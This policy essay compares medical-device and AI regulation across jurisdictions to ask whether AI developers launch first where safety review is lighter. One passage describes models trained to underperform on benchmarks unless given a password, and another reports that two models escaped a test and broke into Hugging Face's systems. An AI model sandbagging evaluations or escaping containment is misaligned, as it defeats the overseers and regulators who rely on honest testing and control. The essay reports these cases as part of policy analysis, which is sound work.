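# Do AI developers launch where safety review is lighter?

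## The question and the rules it concerns

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where, or in what form, to do business in order to fall under less demanding rules. Shipowners do this when they register a vessel in a country with few inspectors, and banks do it when they book a loan through the subsidiary whose supervisor requires the least capital. AI developers could do the same by releasing their models first where safety review is lightest.

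Much of the worry that AI developers will launch where safety review is lighter comes from medical devices. For years, makers of stents, heart valves and other implants sold many new products in Europe before selling them in the United States, because European approval required less evidence. One study later found that devices launched first in Europe had more safety alerts and recalls. Some people infer that AI products will also launch early in lenient jurisdictions, whose residents will discover the faults. If that is right, a country that tightens its review sends part of the risk abroad, and governments have a strong reason to agree on common tests.

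Europe was the lenient market for devices, but the European Union now has a more demanding law than the United States for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude that people can use for many different tasks. If AI developers follow the same pattern as device makers, their products will reach Americans first and Europeans late. Some do reach Europeans late, but safety review is only one of several possible reasons.

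### Four behaviours that look alike

In a staggered launch, a company releases a product in one jurisdiction first and in others later. Device makers did this routinely. The effect on safety depends on the interval between launches, when early users are exposed to undiscovered faults and later users and their regulators can learn from what goes wrong.

Withholding is a decision not to release a product or feature in a particular jurisdiction at all. Analysts often count it together with delay, but the two are better counted separately because their consequences differ. A three-week delay is an inconvenience, while a permanent absence deprives people of any benefits the product has and spares them any harms.

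A developer can also incorporate in another country, train its models there, or test unfinished models on users in a place with few rules. How much it gains depends on what triggers the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's duties for AI models apply once a company first makes a model available in the Union, through an app, a download or a cloud service, wherever the company is based. A firm that moved from Paris to San Francisco would have the same duties for every model it still sold in Paris. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the law may also cover models they never release publicly, and the Commission interprets it to include internal use that is essential to a service for others.

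Lastly, a developer can release a weaker version in the stricter place, with a feature switched off or a smaller model behind the same name. This is the hardest of these behaviours to find in the data, because a list of launch dates shows a simultaneous release. It is also the hardest to judge, because the missing feature may be the dangerous one. In that case, the strict rule has worked as intended, and the people at risk are those who got the full version.

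### What counts as arbitrage of safety review

A thought experiment can separate arbitrage of safety review from other causes of a late launch. Suppose two jurisdictions had identical rules on testing a model for dangerous behaviour, and all else stayed the same. Safety review caused the launch order if the gap between the launch dates would then close, but not if the developer would still launch in the same order.

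Privacy law is the most important case that fails this test. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of information about identifiable people. A company needs a legal ground for each use and must tell people about it, and national data protection authorities can order the company to stop or fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web and full of personal details, so a developer that launches in Europe has to satisfy these authorities. Britain kept a very similar law when it left the EU. A company that stays away because of the GDPR is practising regulatory arbitrage in the broad sense, but it is not avoiding a safety test, so an international agreement on safety tests would not make it launch any sooner.

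The same goes for competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges the largest platforms to open some functions to rivals, and a platform may prefer to hold a feature back rather than do so. A company that delays a launch because it has too few chips to serve another continent, or because its model works poorly in Polish, is even further from arbitrage, since it is not responding to a regulator.

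These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. The most systematic attempt is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that examined model releases by four American developers up to May 2026. GovAI identified data protection as the main regulatory barrier and attributed a few delays to scarce computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI law had delayed any releases, but the period it studied ended before that law became enforceable. The attributions are tentative because they rest on public sources. Companies seldom explain a delay in full, and a company that wants a rule relaxed has a reason to blame that rule for a delay.

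### How a device reached patients before 2021

The analogy with medical devices depends on what the American and European approval systems required. Both sorted devices by risk. The United States has three classes, with stethoscopes in Class I, CT scanners in Class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves in Class III. Europe had four: I, IIa, IIb and III.

In Europe, the manufacturer first determined its device's risk class. For most products in the lowest class, the manufacturer itself declared that the device met the legal requirements. For anything riskier, it hired a notified body, a private organisation that a European state had accredited to certify devices. The manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member state, and paid its fees. The notified body examined the technical file and, for the riskier classes, a clinical evaluation, which could rely on published studies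 of similar devices. Once it had the certificate, the manufacturer put the CE mark on the product and could sell it throughout the EU. No central European agency reviewed the device. This system lasted until May 2021, when the stricter Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced it.

In the United States a single federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, reviewed twenty studies and reports on the two systems and described the American routes. About two-thirds of newly marketed devices need no formal evaluation. Most moderate-risk devices, and some high-risk ones, go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The riskiest devices are supposed to go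 through premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer submits laboratory and animal tests and clinical data on safety and effectiveness. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA evaluated 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices through 510(k) and only 217 original PMA applications.

For a device that needed PMA in America, Europe required a less demanding kind of evidence. The manufacturer had to show that the device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA required evidence that the device was effective, meaning that it left patients better off. For example, a surgeon may place a filter in an artery to catch debris during an operation. An engineer can show that the filter catches debris through bench tests and a small group of patients. Showing that it prevents strokes requires a trial large enough to detect a reduction in strokes, which takes years to run.

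Approval times reflect that difference. An industry report by Gollaher and Goodall, summarised by Kramer and colleagues, found that 46 devices approved through PMA had reached the European market about three years before the American one on average. For devices cleared through 510(k), the gap was about four months and shrinking, and when the FDA asked for no new clinical data, devices reached the American market first more than half the time. The consultant Ralph Jugo looked at 23 devices with both PMA and European approval and found that Europe had approved all of them first, by three and a half years on average. Of seven devices that the FDA rejected, five had European approval.

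These figures are rough because the Gollaher and Goodall report drew on a dozen companies with an interest in the result, its methods are unclear, and Jugo had to estimate some of the European dates. But they agree on a point that matters for AI, which is that the long lag was limited to the roughly 1% of new devices for which the FDA required clinical proof of benefit. The order of launch depended on the cost of evidence rather than a general preference for Europe. In a survey from the same review, manufacturers reported that bringing a PMA device to market cost $94 million in total, including $75 million for FDA-related activities, compared with $31 million and $24 million for a 510(k) device. Trade associations paid for the survey and nobody verified the costs, so the ratio between the two types of device is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

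The stricter system was also less strict than its reputation. Among 123 studies that supported PMA applications for heart and vascular devices between 2000 and 2007, 27% were randomised and 14% were blinded. Of their main measures, 88% were stand-ins, such as whether a treated vessel needed another procedure, rather than final outcomes such as death. Over a similar period, the FDA cleared 228 Class III devices through the lighter 510(k) route. PMA was the stricter of two imperfect filters, and the same will be true of stricter safety review for AI.

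### What an AI developer must do before release

Premarket review, a check that a product must pass before anyone may sell it, hardly exists for general-purpose models outside China. The table shows the rules as of late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Before release, the developer must | Who checks | Does release need official approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Document the model; for the most advanced models, also notify the Commission, test for systemic risks and reduce them | The European AI Office, mostly through documents | No |
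| United States, federal | Do nothing by statute; it may offer early access | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and security agencies | Formally, no |
| California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | State authorities; in Illinois also outside auditors | No |
| United Kingdom | Meet general law such as data protection; no AI-specific duty | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | No |
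| China | Complete a security assessment and a filing, if it will serve the public in mainland China | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices | In effect, yes |

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the broadest of these laws. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A package of amendments postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules relevant to launching a model today are a separate set on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

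Those rules have two tiers, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer, and if it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole Union. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach this threshold. It must also carry out model evaluations, which test a model's capabilities, its safeguards and whether it behaves dangerously, as well as reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents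 and protect the model from theft. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the lower-tier duties but none of the systemic-risk ones.

A voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, largely sets out how a provider does this. Its safety section, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to confirm a written framework for managing risk at least two weeks before launch. The company then identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, which it must finish before the model goes on the market. By the day of launch, it must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a full report with its evaluation results and its reasons for going ahead. The report can be up to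 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

The AI Office does not have to approve the model at any point in the sequence. This is the largest difference from PMA, where the manufacturer waits for a decision. The company tests its own model, usually with some help from outside evaluators, and launches when it judges the risk acceptable. It also doesn't have to prove that the model benefits anyone, a requirement that took device makers years to meet. The burdens the EU adds to a launch are staff time, disclosure and the chance of regulatory trouble afterwards.

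Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself, which may include access to source code. The Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to begin with technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect.

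The US federal government has instead chosen a voluntary approach. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers can show the government their most capable models before release. The government would get access for up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, and the order gives no authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The framework applies to models whose cyber capabilities cross a threshold. Agencies measure those capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Models with openly published weights fall outside the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means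 for China* (2026). Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

It is disputed how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. That argument has merit, because ten days after the order the government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and a developer that saw this may not feel free to decline a government test. The administration presents its approach as cooperation. When it announced an accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive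 order and industry accord*. Outsiders cannot check the rules themselves, because the White House finalised the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This complicates the question of arbitrage, because American review is lighter than European review on paper, but a 30-day government test that a company dares not refuse could delay a launch for longer than anything in the EU code.

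American states have filled part of the gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the new laws in California, New York and Illinois share a core with the EU code: the developer writes and publishes a safety framework, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps against them. Illinois also mandates third-party evaluation, a requirement that legislators in California and New York dropped from their drafts. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California and Illinois normally allow 15 days, but only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

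The state laws cover fewer models than the European one. California and New York target models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above that threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more between it and the lower European threshold. The EU also has developers assess risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The largest companies have to meet both sets of rules and do much of the same work for each. The difference matters most for developers just below the frontier, which have to assess systemic risk in Europe but have no comparable duty in California.

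Britain has no statute on general-purpose AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release with their developers' consent, and its technical staff are among the strongest in any government. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter held up the institute's recruitment as an example for Brussels, while noting that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". A developer that wanted to avoid safety review by launching in London before Paris would only have to comply with data protection law, which is largely the same in both places.

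China comes closest to the kind of approval a device maker would recognise. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice this covers the main chatbots, and their developers wait for the filing to go through before opening them to the public. The tests mostly concern content. Under the national standard for the assessment, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. These requirements are stricter than the European ones and check different things, so the two systems cannot be ranked on a single scale from light to heavy review. The Measures also do not apply to companies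 that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can launch a service abroad before filing at home.

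## When a firm gains by launching first under lighter rules

A company deciding where to launch compares what it would lose by waiting with what it would risk by going early. In an invented example, a product earns $10 million a month in a country with light rules and $15 million a month in a country with strict ones. The strict country's review takes 12 months and costs $20 million. A better product will replace this one after 36 months. The company can launch in both countries after the review, launch in the lightly regulated country immediately and in the strict one after the review, or launch only in the lightly regulated country.

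| Plan (results in $ million) | Basic case | Early launch adds a 10% chance of a failure costing 1,500 | Review takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere after review | 25 × 24 − 20 = 580 | 580 | 855 |
| Launch in the light market first | 10 × 36 + 15 × 24 − 20 = 700 | 550 | 865 |
| Serve only the light market | 10 × 36 = 360 | 210 | 360 |

In the basic case, a company makes $120 million more by launching first in the light market than by waiting for the review to end. This is its monthly earnings in the light market multiplied by the length of the review. The cost of the review and the size of the strict market don't affect the difference, because the company pays for the review and earns the same amount in the strict market under both plans.

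A company gains by staying out of the strict market altogether only if the review costs more than the company would earn there afterwards. In this example, it would earn $360 million, eighteen times the assumed cost of the review. This suggests that companies will delay launches in large, strict markets far more often than they abandon those markets.

The third column adds the risk of going early. Suppose that one product in ten has a fault that the review would have caught, and that the fault costs the company $1.5 billion in compensation, repairs and lost business. The expected loss is $150 million, more than the $120 million gained, so the company does better to wait. The same is true for any extra chance of failure above 8%. But the company counts only the losses it bears. If courts in the light market made it pay for only half the damage, the expected loss would fall to $75 million and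 the company would launch early. A country with little premarket review can therefore still discourage reckless launches through strong liability law.

With a one-month review, the gain from going first shrinks to $10 million, and an extra failure risk of less than 1% offsets it. Regulators have some control over review times. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. In the example, that change would cut the gain from $266 million to $99 million without changing the evidence required.

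Competition, however, makes waiting less profitable. Suppose that rivals launch early in the market with lighter rules and that a company that waits a year loses half its customers there. Waiting now yields $460 million instead of $580 million. Launching first still yields $550 million, even with the 10% risk of failure, so it is the better plan. A company may therefore launch a product that it would have held back if its competitors had done the same.

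### How AI changes the calculation

An AI developer can serve most of the world from one model on the same day, whereas a device maker entering a new country needs distributors, stock and surgeons who know how to use the product. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that developing a model is expensive but serving another customer is cheap. A worldwide release is therefore the natural default, and a late launch in a country usually means that the company has chosen to leave that country out. Leaving a country out is also cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that a company could normally satisfy the law by checking the location of a customer's internet address or by using national app stores.

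A country that receives an AI model late avoids less of the risk than a country that received a stent late, because borders do less to contain a model. A patient in Boston could not easily get a stent sold only in Munich, but a user in Munich can reach an American chatbot by routing the connection through an American server. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them to any country. A criminal in Texas could also use a model available only in America to break into a hospital network in Spain.

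AI products also have short lives, which makes withholding them from the strict market more attractive. If the product in the example lasted six months instead of 36, a 12-month review would shut it out of that market. With a one-month review, going first would still gain only $10 million, but the strict market would earn the company just $75 million after the review, compared with $525 million for the long-lived product. A review costing $80 million would then keep the company away. Frequent updates make review harder to design, because the strict market would hardly be worth serving if a regulator examined every weekly change, but if it examined only the first version, its approval would soon apply to a version that nobody used.

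The EU's current rules do not make developers wait for official approval, so they delay a launch only by the time that European testing and paperwork add to what developers would do anyway. A company that already tests its models for dangerous behaviour before an American release may lose a few days. Uncertainty about how the AI Office will judge its work after launch could matter more. For a company that makes 15% of its sales in Europe, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover equals a fifth of its annual European revenue.

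Moving abroad does not remove these duties. The Act reaches further for AI systems, which are the applications built on models. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, explain that it covers foreign providers whose systems are on the EU market or in service there, and also those whose systems' output is used there. According to the Act's preamble, one reason for this rule is to prevent circumvention. Foreign providers may also have to appoint a representative in the Union. The Commission has used its authority over American firms. In November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

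This extraterritorial reach removes most of the gain from relocating a company, but little of the gain from staggering a launch. A developer that offers a model in America in March and in Europe in June has no duties to its European customers under the Act's market rules until June, and never has any to its American customers under those rules.

### Why a firm might follow the strictest rules everywhere

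Apple now sells phones with USB-C charging ports all over the world because the EU required them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, in which a large market sets strict rules and companies adopt them everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. If AI developers behaved this way, stricter review in Europe would make products safer in America too, instead of shifting the risk there.

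Siegmann and Anderljung turn the argument into two decisions. The company first decides whether the strict market is worth staying in. If it stays, it sells the compliant version elsewhere as well when this condition holds:

*revenue from the compliant version − its running compliance costs > revenue from a separate version − its running compliance costs − the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules − the cost of maintaining two products*

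This comparison covers only sales outside the EU and excludes the fixed cost of complying in Europe, which the company has already paid. Suppose the compliant version would earn $360 million in those markets and a version free of European rules would earn 10% more, or $396 million. If other costs are equal, a separate version is worthwhile only if maintaining it costs less than the $36 million difference.

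Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, and Siegmann and Anderljung adapt them to AI. The market must be large, and they put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. Its rules must be stricter in some respect than those elsewhere. Its regulators must be competent enough to write workable rules and detect breaches. Buyers and sellers must not leave because of the rules. Finally, separate versions must be expensive to make.

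The last condition depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. If a rule affects a model's training data, a separate European version may require a second training run, which gives the company good reason to use one model everywhere. If the company can comply by switching off a feature, it can easily keep two versions. In 2019, for example, Tesla used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged.

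Safety testing will probably spread to countries with lighter rules more easily than safeguards will. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, it already has the results and saves nothing by ignoring them in America. But it can turn on a filter that blocks dangerous questions in one country and leave it off in another. It might still keep the filter on everywhere to avoid having to explain the difference after an accident.

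In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the AI Act would have a Brussels effect, including for some general-purpose models. They were working from a draft that had no special rules for these models. Privacy law gave them grounds for optimism, because a 2019 study they cite found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans two of the GDPR's main rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere.

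The condition about competent regulators now looks the weakest. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A small team can still enforce a law against a handful of large companies, but it has to choose its cases.

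The Brussels effect is also a theory about which version of a product a company sells, and it does not cover when the company releases it in each market. A developer could sell the European version everywhere and still release it in America three months earlier. Siegmann and Anderljung recognise that companies facing compliance costs may build up their business outside the EU first and enter later. They add that this would weaken the effect by making the European market smaller.

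### How companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that European rules will spread in this way. They treat regulation as a game in which each side anticipates the other's next move. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds enforcement too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did in China when it refused to comply with censorship. Companies comply when they expect the regulator to pursue them, and are more likely to evade a law when the regulator lacks the staff to enforce it.

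Governments also compete for investment, and companies can play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator, which is the lead regulator for many of them because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major privacy cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. A company that chooses its headquarters based on who will supervise it is like a device maker shopping for a notified body. The AI Act prevents this for general-purpose models by having the Commission enforce the rules.

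Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes when many countries are involved. Countries may keep different rules and accept some arbitrage, harmonise their rules, follow the strictest large market, or insist on separate regimes even if companies have to build separate products. They expect something close to the last outcome, with cooperation only where both sides gain, because governments treat AI as a matter of national power. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can exploit any differences a government tolerates, but a government that insists on its own rules raises costs for everyone.

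Their main example was the United States' turn to deregulation in early 2025, which they read as an invitation for firms to move operations there. The gap between American rules and those elsewhere has since narrowed in some respects, through the new state laws and federal testing of the most capable models. Rivalry between countries evidently does not stop them from adopting similar safety checks, though it may well prevent a common regulator.

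### Ways round a law without leaving the market

Launching early in a light market is only one way to avoid review, and often not the most profitable. In the basic example, a company earns $700 million by going first in the light market. If it could redesign its product so that the review no longer applied, it would launch everywhere on the first day and earn $900 million. It could spend almost $200 million on lawyers and engineers to do this and still earn more.

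Yew and colleagues describe how companies might do this under the AI Act. They call conduct "avoision" if it obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves money, and they sort the possibilities by the part of the law a company would exploit.

A company might first try to fall outside the Act's scope. It could run an AI system abroad and have employees there use the output to make decisions about Europeans, then argue that only human decisions had entered the Union. It could also train its models abroad, since it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. The company might then try to claim an exemption, either by presenting commercial work as scientific research or by publishing a model under an open licence while holding back what others need to use it.

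A company that cannot avoid the Act might still try to qualify for a less demanding category. It could try to stay below the threshold for systemic risk by using a very large model to train a smaller one that performs almost as well. It could also choose benchmarks that make a model look less capable, or train the model to underperform on them. In experiments, researchers have trained models to score poorly on selected tests unless the prompt contained a password.

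Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new, and relied on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers turned to altering genes with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not cover. The precedents show that companies look for such gaps, but not how many of the gaps in the AI Act would hold up in court. The Act's drafters anticipated some of them.

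Where these methods work, launch dates will understate arbitrage, because a company could design a model to avoid the European duties and still release it in Paris and San Francisco on the same day.

### Does regulation drive developers away?

Companies have warned that the EU's AI Act could affect where they invest as well as where they launch. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter against the draft Act. They wrote that it could lead to "highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad" and to investors withdrawing their capital, according to Fortune (2023). Two years later, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the Act, according to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral were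 among the companies. The executives argued that unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025).

The warning is most convincing for small firms. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add as much as 17% to development costs. A €400,000 expense is minor for a company that spends $100 million training a model, but significant for a start-up with ten employees. Siegmann and Anderljung expect smaller companies to cut back in Europe and large ones to keep investing, because large ones already have compliance departments and the rules keep out competitors. The loss might never appear in launch records, since they leave out products whose founders went elsewhere or gave up.

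OpenAI has made a similar argument to governments. In a submission to a British copyright consultation in 2025, which Abiri cites, it said that companies choose where to train models partly by regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, and that talent follows. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, although the survey attributed this to shortages of growth capital and skilled staff, which lighter safety rules would not fix.

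Abiri replies that governments are giving up safety for an advantage they will not get. He argues that the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. The second assumption bears most directly on arbitrage. Abiri disputes it by citing Bradford's work, which attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. He also points to China, where the industry kept growing even though the mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

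Some of Abiri's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Financial firms that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator had selected them, so they may have been better firms to begin with. The survey in which investors asked for clearer rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing an estimate that the American banking reforms of 2010 raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest. His evidence refutes the claim that any safety rule drives companies out, but it doesn't show whether the EU's rules are well designed.

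Abiri notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. That is a good reason for a government not to give up safety for a few months of speed. It is a weaker reason for a company whose model will be obsolete in six months, because those few months may be most of the time the company has to sell it.

If a company can win lighter rules by threatening to leave, it doesn't need to leave, and it has a reason to make the threat even if it doesn't mean it. In their 2025 letter, the executives asked the EU to postpone its rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The EU kept to its date for the model rules but postponed the high-risk ones, in amendments that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to July 2026. Other governments and industries had pressed for the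 same thing, so the letter may have made no difference.

### What to look for in the evidence

Devices that needed clinical proof of benefit reached the American market long after they launched elsewhere, which suggests that long reviews lead firms to launch elsewhere first. If so, more new products should launch elsewhere first after a review gets longer, as Europe's did for devices in 2021. And if review catches dangerous faults, products sold before a strict review should be recalled more often than products that went through one first.

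If safety review delays AI launches, the delay should mainly affect models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It should also grow after August 2025, when the duties on these models began to apply, or after August 2026, when the Commission could start to impose fines. Britain is a useful comparison because it has almost the same privacy law as the EU but no AI Act. If a model launches late in both places, something other than the Act probably held it up. A delay only in the EU suggests that EU law was the cause, though the law responsible could also be the Digital Markets Act.

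The Brussels effect implies that Americans and Europeans will get the same model with the same safeguards, while fragmentation implies more missing features and separate versions. If industry is right about investment, more developers and training sites should leave strict jurisdictions after new rules arrive than cheaper electricity and easier capital can explain, whereas if Abiri is right, this should not happen. Avoidance would be the hardest to detect, but it could show up as an unusual number of models trained with just under 10^25 operations.

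## Recall rates of devices launched first in Europe

Evidence from medical devices can test two of these predictions: that long reviews send launches elsewhere, and that products sold before a strict review are less safe. Most of the worry about Europe comes from a study that bears on both, *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016). It followed 309 devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts and recalls were about twice as common among devices approved in Europe before the United States as among the rest.

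Hwang and colleagues found the devices by searching public and commercial databases for press releases and announcements of approvals. They searched the FDA's records for American approvals, and the databases of the FDA and European regulators for alerts and recalls, up to January 2016. They chose three fields that account for most high-risk devices in clinical use. According to NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*, 245 of the devices were cardiovascular, 36 orthopaedic and 28 neurological. The researchers classed 75 of all the devices as major innovations.

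Of the 309 devices, 206 also won American approval. Europe approved 129 of these first and the United States 77. The EU-first group also includes the 103 devices that had no American approval, which brings it to 232. Alerts or recalls followed for 62 devices in the EU-first group (27%) and 11 in the US-first group (14%). Some press reports describe the EU-first group incorrectly, including TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, which describes all 232 as not yet approved in the United States.

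Those 103 devices probably have different regulatory histories in America. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, traced 27 new heart and vascular devices with the CE mark and found that only seven had American approval. Another seven were in trials that the FDA had authorised. For four, the FDA had refused approval or the American trial or application had stopped over doubts about safety or effectiveness. Twelve had neither approval nor a trial, and some of their makers may never have meant to sell in America. A high alert rate among devices that the FDA turned down would be evidence in favour of its review, but a high rate among devices that nobody submitted to the FDA would be little evidence either way.

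### What the hazard ratio means

The percentages treat all the devices alike, although one approved in 2005 had about twice as long to run into trouble as one approved in 2010. Hwang and colleagues therefore also used a Cox proportional hazards model, the standard way to compare how fast an event happens in different groups. Each time a device gets its first alert, the model compares it with all the devices that have gone equally long without one. A device with no alert by January 2016 counts up to that date and then drops out. The model has this form:

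*alert rate at time t = baseline rate at time t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

The baseline rate can rise or fall over a device's life. Each *x* is the value of a device characteristic, such as 1 if Europe approved the device first and 0 if not, and each *b* measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the rate. For a yes-or-no characteristic, exp(*b*) is the hazard ratio. The model assumes that this ratio stays the same however long the device has been on sale.

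Devices approved first in Europe had a hazard ratio of 2.9 for a first safety alert or recall, compared with similar devices approved first in the US. If 2% of US-first devices had their first alert or recall each year, about 5.8% of EU-first devices would. After five years, about 10% of US-first devices and 26% of EU-first devices would have had at least one. For recalls alone, NeuroNews International reports a hazard ratio of 4.6.

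"Otherwise similar" means similar in time, field of medicine, regulatory pathway and company size, which the model held constant. The model also had separate indicators for devices approved first in the EU and devices approved only there, so the 2.9 should compare the 129 devices that reached Europe first and America later with the 77 that reached America first and Europe later. The raw counts are not enough to show that the 129 had a higher alert rate, because they are also consistent with those devices having the same 14% rate as the US-first devices, if 44 of the 103 Europe-only devices had alerts.

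The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the data are compatible with an alert rate only 40% higher and with one six times as high. The unadjusted comparison is even less certain. NeuroNews International reports a risk ratio of 2.1, with an interval that starts at 1.0, which would mean no difference. Adjustment made the gap larger, which is a little unusual. Only 73 devices had an alert or recall, so a model with at least six variables may be sensitive to how the researchers set it up.

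### Launch order followed the review gap

Hwang and colleagues also measured how long devices took to get from one market to the other. The median American delay was one month for devices that needed only 510(k) clearance, according to TCTMD, and 36.3 months for those that needed a new PMA.

That agrees closely with the industry estimates of four months and three years, and Hwang and colleagues used announcements and regulators' records rather than figures volunteered by companies. Other counts of the high-risk devices also show a European lead. BCG's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012) puts the average at 43 months for PMA approvals from 2000 to 2011. The lead was three to seven years for the seven devices in Wild and colleagues' sample that had reached both markets.

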